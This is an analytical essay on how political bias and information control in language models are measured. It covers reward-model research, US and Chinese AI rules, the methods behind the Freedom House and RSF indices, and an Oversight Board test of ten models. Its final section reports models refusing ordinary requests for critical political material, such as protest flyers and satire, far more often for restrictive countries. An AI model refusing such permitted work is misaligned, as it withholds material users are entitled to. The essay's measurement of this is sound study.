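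The argument for accuracy is strong, but someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a model to assert a claim. Suppose a model gives each of 100 disputed claims a 90% chance of being true, and its estimates are accurate. Asserting them all would mislead users about roughly ten, while treating them all as open questions would understate the evidence for the roughly ninety that are true. Which error is worse is a value judgement, and the answer is probably different for vaccines than for sports. The model can avoid most of the problem by saying how strong the evidence is, though a reader who is sure that a claim is false may still see that as slant.

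Evidence alone also can't settle a question that mixes fact and value. Whether to abolish the death penalty, for example, depends both on whether executions deter murder and on what murderers deserve. Alibaba's model answered that abolition would show that human life is always valuable. The answer mentioned neither deterrence nor the victims' families, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. Checking the answer for accuracy would not have revealed that lean.

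Some people would also exempt certain values from balance. Fisher and colleagues tested models on questions drawn from the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and decided in advance that a good answer would simply affirm the right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 69% of the time. Whether that is false balance or fair treatment depends on whether human rights are open to debate. The researchers took the position that they are not, which is a reasonable moral judgment, but an auditor who adopts it goes beyond the evidence.

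### Does training for truth move a model to the left?

If accurate answers tend to resemble one party's positions, training a model to be truthful may also give it a measurable political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this on reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. A reward model scores possible answers during post-training, and the assistant learns to write answers that score well.

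The researchers trained reward models to give true statements higher scores than false ones. They used four sets of examples: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. Very few of the examples were political, and the researchers removed the ones they found. They trained reward models of three sizes on each set, making 12 combinations, then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics.

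In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. This lean was usually greater in larger models, and it varied by topic. In the researchers' regression, right-wing statements have a general coefficient of −0.050. Adding the coefficient for each topic gives a total that is positive where right-wing statements scored higher. The total is about −0.23 for labour unions, −0.07 for climate change, +0.03 for taxation and +0.15 for the death penalty.

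The experiment doesn't show that the facts favour the left. The reward models had a clear preference on whether to keep the death penalty, which no fact from Wikipedia or a science quiz can settle, so they must have learned something besides truth. They may have learned a writing style that true statements share with certain political statements. The researchers tested this with a simple model that uses only short word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the machine-written facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean in the other three sets. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left-wing ones sound more like an encyclopedia.

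A comparison with reward models trained for an unrelated purpose could show whether truthfulness matters or whether almost any such training has this effect. Fulay and colleagues leave that question to future research. The largest model they trained had 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The study is a reason to check whether truthfulness training has political side effects, but it can't establish whether a developer has to choose between truth and balance.

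### The American procurement rules

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, requires the language models that the United States government buys to follow two principles: "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, it must be nonpartisan and must not tilt its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

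The words "intentionally" and "readily" are important. A developer whose model leans left because of its training text has not obviously broken the rule against building in partisan judgements, so a score from the Political Compass or from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey would not prove a breach. A developer can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results, which makes that part of the rule closer to a labelling requirement than to a requirement of balance.

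The order's examples are less even-handed. One is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which was a factual error by any standard. But the order also counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and gives no example of a right-wing dogma. Whether employers treat otherwise similar applicants differently by race is partly an empirical question. A vendor could reasonably be unsure whether the order would classify a model that reports research on this question as truth-seeking or as promoting a dogma.

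The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It sets no pass mark. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
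- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about training, system prompts, filters and bias test results. OMB's example of a bias test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which describes the kind of test Anthropic runs. Agencies can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

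Agencies have since applied these principles in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made procedures for them mandatory across the department in May 2026. In October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on both principles and called compliance mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, moved the other way. Its March draft named DEI as an example of a prohibited dogma, and its June draft dropped the example but kept the prohibition, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still had major objections to the revised draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry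 concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points.

The final clause mostly drops that phrase and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". It instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

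However, GSA kept considerable power over the outcome. It may test a model for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft did not require GSA to disclose its benchmarks in advance. A company that knows there is a reference point but not what it is may avoid any answer that an official could dislike.

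### China's refusal tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism. The same article specifically bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or is pornographic. The Measures also direct companies to make their output more accurate and reliable.

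The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a technical standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, turns these duties into tests. It builds on a 2024 technical document. According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, that document supports the security assessment required by Article 17 of the Measures. Companies carry out these assessments themselves, and AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English copy of the 2024 document, describes the document as written for that purpose.

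The compliance website Tech Jack Solutions summarises the thresholds. A company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The company tests 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the first sample and no more than 15 (5%) of the second. A general test bank also covers 31 kinds of risk.

A company can't comply by blocking every question about politics, because a model that refuses everything passes the refusal test but fails the other. The model also needs some margin, since one that refuses exactly 95% of the questions it should refuse has only about a 57% chance of passing on a random sample of 300, compared with about 98% for one that refuses 97%.

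The limit on unnecessary refusals probably protects users on many questions, but its effect on information depends on which questions are in the bank. If the bank includes questions about Chinese history or the political system, the company has to train its model to answer them in terms the authorities accept. That could replace refusals with soft censorship, which would lower the refusal rate that an outside auditor measures without giving users any more information.

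"Safety" has a broad meaning in these documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft companion standard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, and notes that the draft's definition of safety includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The testing standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, but a company that needs to pass a security assessment still has a good reason to follow the standard.

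### Comparing the two sets of rules

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Standard | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values and a list of prohibited content |
| Pass mark | None in OMB's guidance | At least 95% refusals in one sample, at most 5% in the other |
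| Testing | Vendors supply documents; GSA may run its own tests | Companies assess themselves for the regulator |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract and some removal costs | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

Both governments ask for accuracy, use terms that officials can interpret broadly, and circulated drafts for comment. Their rules differ most in how they affect models offered to the public. An American company can refuse the federal contract and still offer the same model to everyone else, while a company that fails to comply in China can lose access to the public. But federal contracts are valuable, and a company that prefers to maintain only one model may give all its users the version it built for the government.

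The rules also differ in the behaviour they require. To pass China's tests, a model must refuse certain questions even if it could answer them truthfully. The American texts list no questions to refuse, and under their truth-seeking principle, the truth of an answer is always at least a partial defence. If China's refusal bank included a question about a sensitive event in Chinese history, a single version of a model could not satisfy both governments.

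Information control includes steering by a company under state pressure, so the American rules could produce it too, for instance if vendors trained their models to avoid research on discrimination. Hall observes that the administration has not explained how to enforce its policy without sliding into government censorship. To show that the rules had led to information control, researchers would need evidence of a change, such as a difference between the same model's answers before and after the vendor prepared it for a federal contract. China's rules explicitly require models to restrict answers, but researchers would still have to measure how far a given model complies.

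Compliance with either set of rules is a clear reference point for a narrow claim. "This model refused 30 of the 300 questions it should have answered" is a level claim that anyone with the question bank can check. It shows that the model failed the standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard is neutral.

### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no user survey, body of evidence or government could supply a truly neutral standard. They say that every response to a political topic takes some position, and that silence does too, because doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. We also couldn't verify that a model was neutral, since we can't fully know its developer's intentions or foresee the effects of its answers. And because language models choose their words partly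 at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give biased answers in individual conversations.

They nevertheless think that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to do so:

- In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias.
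- Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike, reflect each user's own politics, or come with documents that describe its biases.
- Across the whole market, many models with different leanings can balance one another.

Some of these approximations conflict. A model that treats every user alike gives about the same answer whoever asks, while a model that reflects users' politics changes its answer with the asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel's models moved to the right for a conservative Republican, they became less neutral in the first sense and more neutral in the second. We have to choose which kind of neutrality we mean before we can say how close a model is to it, so Raz's point about degrees doesn't remove the need for a reference point.

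Fisher and colleagues also measured how often models used each approach. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political questions, which matched the response the researchers wanted. But GPT-4o also classified the answers, and the researchers checked only 15 outputs per dataset, with 75% agreement. The result helps illustrate the categories but is weak evidence about which model is the most neutral.

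The impossibility argument does defeat level claims that call a model neutral or biased without naming a reference point. If perfect neutrality is impossible, every model is biased in this sense, so calling a particular model biased adds no information. The argument does not defeat level claims that name and defend a reference point. Fisher and colleagues allow for such claims when they accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share certain values. An auditor can still say that most Democrats and Republicans perceived an answer as left-leaning, or that a model misstated the evidence on a vaccine.

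Difference claims are much less exposed to disputes about neutrality, because comparing two models doesn't require a neutral point. An auditor can also manage random variation by asking each question many times. But a difference claim still needs a scale, and the choice of scale can be political. Suppose one model is 10 points to the left of another on economic questions and 10 points to its right on immigration. If the two topics count equally, the models have the same overall score. If economics counts double, the first model is 3.3 points to the left, and if immigration counts double, it is 3.3 points to the right. An auditor can avoid choosing weights by reporting the topics separately, since the weights don't affect the result for each topic.

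## How do Freedom House and RSF build their scores, and are the scores biased?

The American and Chinese rules each apply in one country, so comparing information control across countries requires a broader measure. The best-known ones come from Freedom House, an advocacy organisation in Washington, and Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation in Paris. Both turn expert judgements about a country into a number, usually between 0 and 100. Governments and journalists have long relied on these numbers, and two recent studies of language models have used them too. According to *Should we trust democracy ratings?*, an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, uses Freedom House's ratings to decide which countries qualify for its money, so a biased rating can cost a country aid.

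### Freedom in the World

Freedom House has published its main survey, Freedom in the World, since the 1970s. Its latest methodology (Freedom House, 2026) covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts answer 25 questions about each place and award 0 to 4 points per question. Ten questions concern political rights, such as whether the last election was fair, and are worth 40 points. The other 15 concern civil liberties, such as whether judges are independent, and are worth 60. Analysts can also subtract up to four points if a government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a territory, so the lowest possible total is −4.

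Only one question, worth 4 points, covers whether the media are free and independent. Another 4 points depend on whether people can talk about politics without fear of surveillance or retribution. Most of the other questions concern matters such as corruption, property rights and domestic violence. In theory, a country could lose all 8 of those points and still score 92, so the total is a fairly imprecise measure of information control.

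For the 2026 edition of Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, 134 analysts drafted the scores using news reports, academic work, reports by campaigning groups and contacts in the countries. They defended their drafts at regional meetings with Freedom House staff and 28 outside advisers. Participants try to reach a consensus, but the staff make the final decision. *Freedom in the World Research Methodology* (2025) puts the number of advisers for the 2025 edition at about 40.

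Freedom House analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only if something has happened, such as a crackdown on the media. This keeps a score from jumping whenever a country gets a new analyst. But a mistake in an old score can persist for years, and a slow decline without a dramatic event may go partly unrecorded, although Freedom House says it occasionally registers gradual changes.

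Freedom House also labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free, based on the average of its ratings for political rights and civil liberties. The two count equally, even though their maximum scores differ. According to Democracy Web's *About Freedom in the World*, a country with 36 to 40 points for political rights gets a rating of 1, one with 30 to 35 points gets a 2, and so on down to 7. Civil liberties get a rating in the same way. A country whose two ratings average 2.5 or less is Free, and one with an average from 3 to 5 is Partly Free. Freedom House stopped presenting these ratings in its reports in 2020 but still uses the formula.

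Because of the bands, a country rated Free can have a lower total than one rated Partly Free. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties gets ratings of 2 and 3, so it is Free with a total of 65. A country with 29 and 43 points gets two 3s, so it is Partly Free with a total of 72. Which country a researcher ranks as freer therefore depends on whether they compare labels or totals.

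### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House's separate survey, Freedom on the Net, is closer to information control. Its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, worth up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for limits on content and 40 for users' rights. A country with 70 points or more is rated Free, and one with fewer than 40 is rated Not Free. Nine of the 25 points for access depend on infrastructure, prices and similar barriers, so a poor country can lose points for slow connections even if its government blocks nothing.

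Tight budgets have changed who does the scoring. Freedom House used to recruit at least one outside researcher or organisation per country to write a report, propose scores and attend a review meeting. For the 2025 edition, its own staff scored all 72 countries and consulted independent experts about most of them. Vesteinsson (2026) reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that the next edition covered only 38 countries. Georgia dropped from Free to Partly Free in that edition. The United States scored 73 and would become Partly Free if it lost four points.

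### RSF's five indicators

RSF scores 180 countries and territories for its World Press Freedom Index (WPFI). It defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest, without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their physical or mental safety. RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026) describes a questionnaire in 25 languages for journalists, researchers, human rights defenders and other experts. It has 35 questions and subquestions on politics, 26 on law, 26 on economics, 22 on society and culture, and 15 on safety.

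RSF scores each of the five subjects from 0 to 100, and a country's total is the average of the five. Because the subjects have equal weight but different numbers of questions, one safety question moves the total about 1.6 times as much as one political question. RSF calls a country's situation good from 85 points, satisfactory from 70, problematic from 55, difficult from 40, and very serious below 40.

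The safety score also includes a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets in the previous calendar year. An arrest or a physical attack counts as 1, a prison term as 25 to 50 depending on its length, a kidnapping as 50 and a killing as 100. RSF divides the total by the base-10 logarithm of the population, which is 7 for a country of ten million people and 9 for a country of a billion. This barely corrects for size, because if both countries have the same rate of abuses per inhabitant, the larger one will have 100 times as many abuses and its adjusted total will still be about 78 times as high.

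The count makes up a third of the safety score and a fifteenth of the total, so even the worst possible record lowers a country's score by only 6.7 points. This helps explain why Palestine ranked 156th and India 157th in 2026, which surprised many people. Newslaundry's *Palestine freer for journalists than India* (2026) points out that the Israeli army had killed more than 220 journalists in Gaza since October 2023, by RSF's figures. But killings affect the index mainly through safety, which is worth 20 of the 100 points. A territory that scores 0 for safety can match one that scores 50 by scoring 12.5 points higher on each of the other four indicators.

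Palestine had ranked 163rd the year before, and India 151st. RSF attributed Palestine's rise to the ceasefire of October 2025. Newslaundry reports that Palestine improved most on the economic and political indicators, while India declined on the political, economic and legal ones.

### One country under two weighting rules

An invented country shows how much the equal weights can matter.

| Indicator | Score | Questions |
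|---|---|---|
| Political | 45 | 35 |
| Legal | 50 | 26 |
| Economic | 50 | 26 |
| Sociocultural | 65 | 22 |
| Safety | 70 | 15 |

Under RSF's rule, the total is (45 + 50 + 50 + 65 + 70)/5 = 56, and the country has "noticeable problems". If we weight each indicator by its number of questions instead, the total is

(45×35 + 50×26 + 50×26 + 65×22 + 70×15) / 124 = 53.7

and the situation is "difficult". Nothing has changed in the country or in the experts' answers. RSF's rule seems easier to defend, since the alternative makes politics more important merely because the questionnaire has more questions about it. But no fact about press freedom tells us that safety and economics matter equally.

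### RSF's new method in 2022

RSF replaced its method in 2022. According to DW Akademie, the old questionnaire had 87 questions on six subjects, including pluralism, transparency and infrastructure, and the best possible score was 0. The new questionnaire initially had 123 questions, and the best possible score became 100. RSF also adopted its current definition of press freedom. RSF (2022) urged caution in comparing that year's scores and ranks with those of 2021.

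The United Kingdom, for example, went from 33rd to 24th. Press Gazette (2022), a British trade magazine, gave the earlier ranks for context but repeated the warning. Finding out how much of a rise like this came from the new method would require scoring the same year with both the old and new methods.

RSF (2026) announced that the world's average score was the lowest in the index's 25-year history, and that for the first time more than half of all countries were in the two worst categories. This may be a fair description of the world, but the averages before and after 2022 measure different things. Comparing 2026 with 2022 is more reliable than comparing it with earlier years.

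### Do American allies score higher?

The best statistical evidence of bias concerns Freedom House's early decades. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, studied ratings of democracy from 1972 to 1988 and looked for errors that were specific to the person or organisation doing the rating. They treated each rating as a sum:

rating = democracy + judge's habit + random error

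We can separate the first two parts when several judges each rate the same countries on several aspects. Suppose one judge rates both elections and civil liberties in monarchies more generously than the others do. Random errors wouldn't consistently favor monarchies on both aspects, so the pattern suggests that this judge tends to favor them.

Bollen and Paxton found such errors throughout the 17 years. The errors were related to characteristics of the countries, so they don't average out as random noise would when a researcher compares groups of countries. They could arise from the information a judge has, how the judge interprets it, or how the judge converts a conclusion into a number. The method detects only differences between judges, so it can't distinguish an error that all the judges share from a fact about the country.

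The political scientist Nils Steiner tested a more specific accusation, that Freedom House favours US allies, in *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, the manuscript of an article published in 2016. He examined whether a country's ties to the United States could explain the gap between its Freedom House rating and its ratings in other democracy indices. If Freedom House rates a US ally above a country that other indices rate equally, that one case shows little, but the same pattern across many countries and years suggests favouritism.

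Steiner found consistent evidence of a substantial bias before 1989, while the results for later years were less consistent and suggested a smaller bias. The design can't completely rule out other explanations. Errors in the other indices could explain the gap, though comparing Freedom House with several of them makes this less likely. American allies might also do better on something that Freedom House counts and the other indices leave out, such as property rights.

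Raymond Gastil, a specialist in regional studies, designed Freedom House's survey and produced it until 1989, when the organization set up a larger team. Both studies' clearest results therefore come from a period when the ratings depended heavily on one man's judgement. The Cold War ended at about the same time, so we can't tell from comparing the two periods whether the new team or the new politics reduced the bias. We shouldn't assume that today's scores are as biased as the older ones, or that the bias has gone.

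In its *FAQ*, Freedom House responds to the charge of political bias by saying that it vets analysts before hiring them, asks them to tie every score change to real events, and compares the results with those of other countries. These steps should catch a careless or eccentric analyst, but they are less likely to catch an assumption that everyone at the review meeting shares.

### Money and the meaning of freedom

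Critics often point to Freedom House's funding. The American government provided 66% of it in 2006 and 86% in 2016, according to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Freedom House*. Freedom House (2026) states that it used no government money to produce the latest Freedom in the World. Funding can give an organisation a motive for bias, but it takes a test like Steiner's to find out whether the motive affected the scores.

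Freedom House gave its own country, the United States, 81 points in 2026, the lowest US score so far (L'Orient Today, 2026). This counts against a simple home-country bias, though it is weak evidence about how Freedom House treats US allies. *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020), from the American technology think tank ITIF, even argues that Freedom House's Freedom on the Net report unfairly penalises countries like the United States and should concentrate on real violations, such as political persecution.

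Another objection concerns the idea of freedom behind the questions. The political scientist Diego Giannone argued in 2010 that Freedom House's measure reflects a neoliberal view, in which freedom mostly means limits on the state and includes a market economy. The journalist Ilya Lozovsky, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *United States Less Democratic Than it Used to Be*, also lists a "neo-liberal bias" among the problems scholars have documented, but he considers the index's account indispensable.

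The 2026 questions partly support the objection. One covers the right to own property and set up a business, but another covers trade unions, and a third covers exploitation by employers and barriers to social mobility. Each is worth 4 points. Freedom House replies that it derived its indicators from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and that people in all regions want these rights. But the Declaration also includes a right to an adequate standard of living, including food, housing and medical care, which no question in the survey covers directly. Freedom House chose among the Declaration's rights, and a socialist could reasonably have chosen differently.

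Giannone also objected to changes in the questions over time. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016) says that the organisation introduces changes gradually and doesn't revise old scores to match. In 2018, for example, it dropped an optional question that had given points to traditional monarchies that had no parties or real elections but consulted the public in some way. Freedom House says this affected very few countries, but a drop in their scores that year may reflect the new rules.

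### Who fills in RSF's questionnaire?

RSF doesn't publish the names of its respondents. Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *RSF's World Press Freedom Index* (2026) criticizes RSF for also withholding the number of respondents per country, their affiliations and how it selects them. RSF replied that it keeps identities confidential because experts in some countries could face prison or death. That is a good reason to withhold names, but RSF could publish the number of respondents for most countries without endangering anyone. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a country's score is based on only a few opinions.

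India's government has made similar complaints for years, calling the sample too small and the method questionable. Rajpurohit (2023), in *Press freedom index*, reports that RSF described these objections as an attempt to "destabilize" the index. RSF may be right about the motive, but the complaint about the sample still deserves an answer.

Some of Al Jazeera Journalism Review's other criticisms are weaker. The review describes RSF's advisers as a panel of Europeans, but RSF's list of the people who helped design the method includes professors at the universities of Miami and Cape Town. The review also notes that 65% of RSF's money came from public grants in 2024, partly from Swedish and French agencies, and that Sweden ranked third and France 21st. Two countries' ranks can't show that donors get better scores. Al Jazeera also has a stake in the dispute, since Israel has banned the network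 and killed some of its journalists.

The review is more persuasive about the limits of the questionnaire. It argues that the political questions deal mainly with pressure from national and local governments, while a foreign army may be what stops a Palestinian reporter from working. It also questions why Israel ranked as high as 116th. RSF pointed out that Israel had fallen 30 places since 2022. A fuller answer is that both organizations' country scores measure conditions inside a territory, not everything its government does. Freedom House states that its survey counts the harm from a state's air strikes abroad mainly in the score of the place that was hit.

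### Would counting events be more objective?

In 2023, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert judgement in general. Freedom House and other expert-based projects had reported a worldwide decline in democracy. Little and Meng used measures that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists are in prison or have been killed. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the way experts judge countries may have changed, perhaps because the experts had read so much about democracy in crisis.

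Knutsen, Coppedge, Edgell and colleagues from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which produces one of the expert-based datasets, replied in 2024. They accept that every project has to balance wide coverage of democracy against the risk of bias, but argue that Little and Meng's indicators cover too few aspects of democracy and that even these "objective" measures involve judgement.

Counts of journalists killed in Gaza illustrate the second point. RSF counts more than 220, at least 70 of them killed because of their work or while doing it. The Palestinian Journalists Syndicate and Al Jazeera count 260. The totals differ because even counting deaths requires deciding who was a journalist and why that person died.

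Suppose a president's friend buys the main television station and tells the newsroom to drop its investigations. No journalist goes to prison, and the president wins the next election by the usual margin. A measure like Little and Meng's would show no change, though most people would say the press had become less free. RSF's count of abuses has the same weakness. It gives a perfect 100 to a country with no recorded abuses, but a government that has frightened every reporter into silence may have no reason to arrest one. This is why RSF also needs the questionnaire.

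But experts may lower a country's scores even when nothing there has changed, for example after reading ten years of alarming books about democracy. A reader of the index couldn't tell this decline from a real one. Skaaning (2018), which compares the two kinds of data, starts from the principle that indicators should above all match the concept they are meant to measure. On that principle, expert judgement is hard to avoid for press freedom. Event counts remain a useful check, especially when the experts report a small change everywhere at once.

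### How V-Dem corrects for strict and lenient experts

V-Dem also uses experts, but it tries to estimate their errors instead of settling their disagreements in a meeting. Around five experts independently rate each country and year on each question, usually by choosing one of several ordered categories. A statistical model then estimates the country's true level and each expert's strictness at the same time.

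For an expert with threshold τ for a given category, the model says roughly that

P(expert chooses that category or a better one) = Φ((z − τ)/σ)

where z is the country's true level, σ is the size of the expert's random errors, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Let z be 1.2 and σ be 0.5. A lenient expert with a threshold of 1.0 chooses the category or a better one 66% of the time, and a strict expert with a threshold of 1.5 does so only 27% of the time. They agree about the country and still give it different ratings.

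The model gives less weight to experts with large random errors. It has to infer those errors from disagreement among experts, so if four repeat the same conventional view and a better-informed fifth disagrees, the fifth may look unreliable.

The formula also shows why hiring more experts isn't enough. If the experts on Peru rate only Peru, we can raise every τ and z for Peru by the same amount without changing any probability, so we can't tell from the ratings whether Peru has a problem or just has strict experts. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country. If an expert on Peru also rates Chile lower than Chile's own experts do, the model can attribute part of Peru's low ratings to strictness. But experts often know less about the second country, and people who know two countries well are hard to find.

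Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries, avoid that problem because all the experts can rate them without special knowledge. A vignette might describe a country with many private newspapers whose editors avoid stories about the army. Every expert reads the same facts, so if one rates the country 1 and another rates it 2, the difference must come from how they use the scale. The method assumes that experts apply the same standards to an invented country as to a real one.

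Vignettes could also help with Little and Meng's worry that experts may be growing more pessimistic. If all the experts became stricter over ten years, comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it, because they would still agree. But the invented country in a vignette never changes, so a lower rating for the same vignette ten years later would suggest that the experts had become more pessimistic.

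Vignettes are much less useful against the bias Steiner looked for, because an invented country has no alliance with the United States. An expert who favours American allies could rate every vignette fairly and still rate a real ally too generously. V-Dem's model would correct this only if other experts on the same country didn't share the preference.

### Which comparisons can the scores support?

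Comparisons between very different countries are reliable. Freedom House defends the idea of measuring freedom with the example that people in North Korea are less free than people in Finland, and no plausible choice of weights or experts would reverse that. For less obvious pairs, readers can compare scores on each of RSF's five indicators. A country that scores higher on all five will have the higher total whatever the weights, but if each country is ahead on some indicators, their order depends partly on RSF's decision to weight the indicators equally.

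Small differences in rank mean little. Neither Freedom House nor RSF gives a margin of error, while V-Dem publishes a range of likely values for each estimate. The invented country above moved 2.3 points when only the weights changed, and a shift of that size could move a country several ranks where scores are close together. A country can also rise in rank without improving, because other countries fall below it. Newslaundry recalls that in 2024, when India moved up, RSF itself called some countries' rises "misleading" for this reason.

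Changes over time are more trustworthy when the researcher follows a country's score instead of its rank and compares only scores produced by the same method. Freedom House starts from the previous year's score, which helps because an old error carries over and cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from the next. Large changes with a known cause are the best evidence. For example, Freedom House (2026) moved Malawi from Partly Free to Free after the president lost an election and accepted defeat. Fiji made the same move after several years of gradual progress, so a researcher who used only the labels would see a sudden change that didn't happen. A small decline across many countries is harder to interpret, since it could reflect a change in the experts rather than in the countries.

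Freedom on the Net or RSF's index is a better choice for studying information control than the total score from Freedom in the World. Freedom House has also released the score for each question since 2013, so researchers can use the one on free and independent media alone, although its scale from 0 to 4 sorts all countries into only five levels.

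## What happened when language model studies used these freedom scores?

Two studies from 2026 used country scores to test whether governments' restrictions on speech show up in language models. The Oversight Board compared how often models refused to criticise governments that Freedom House rates Free and Not Free. Waight and colleagues used RSF's index to test whether models write more favourably about a country in its own language when its press is less free. The studies need different reference points because the first measures refusals in English and the second measures favourable wording across languages, though Fortune (2026) presented both as signs that American models may not be immune to Chinese censorship.

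### How the Oversight Board tested ten models

In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were yes-or-no questions about whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

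Each request concerned one of ten places and named one of four targets there: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, or the government as a whole. With five repetitions, this made 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

The Board called a place restrictive if it had laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforced them. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey did, and Freedom House rated all five Not Free in both of its surveys. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States had no such laws or hardly enforced them, and Freedom House rated them Free. The disputes over Freedom House's scores matter little for groups this far apart. Thailand and Turkey are also American allies, so a bias towards allies can't explain why they are in the restrictive group.

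The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address. They switched off the hosting companies' optional content filters and used a system prompt that told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore describe the underlying models rather than the chatbots that companies build on them. However, AP (2026) reported the results as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot.

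A language model sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. The Board defined refusal broadly enough to include a limerick without any criticism, or an answer to an opinion question that gave both sides but no yes or no. Anthropic trains Claude to give that kind of answer, so the refusal rate for opinion questions partly measures even-handedness.

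### Which models refused?

The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. Refusal rates for the other requests were similar across the two groups. The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both, and they refused 92% of requests involving violence for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones.

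The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both the model with a 29-point gap and one of the two that refused nothing. Meta's Llama had about the same gap as the two DeepSeek models. Neither the company nor its country predicts the result, and a user's experience depends heavily on which model the product uses.

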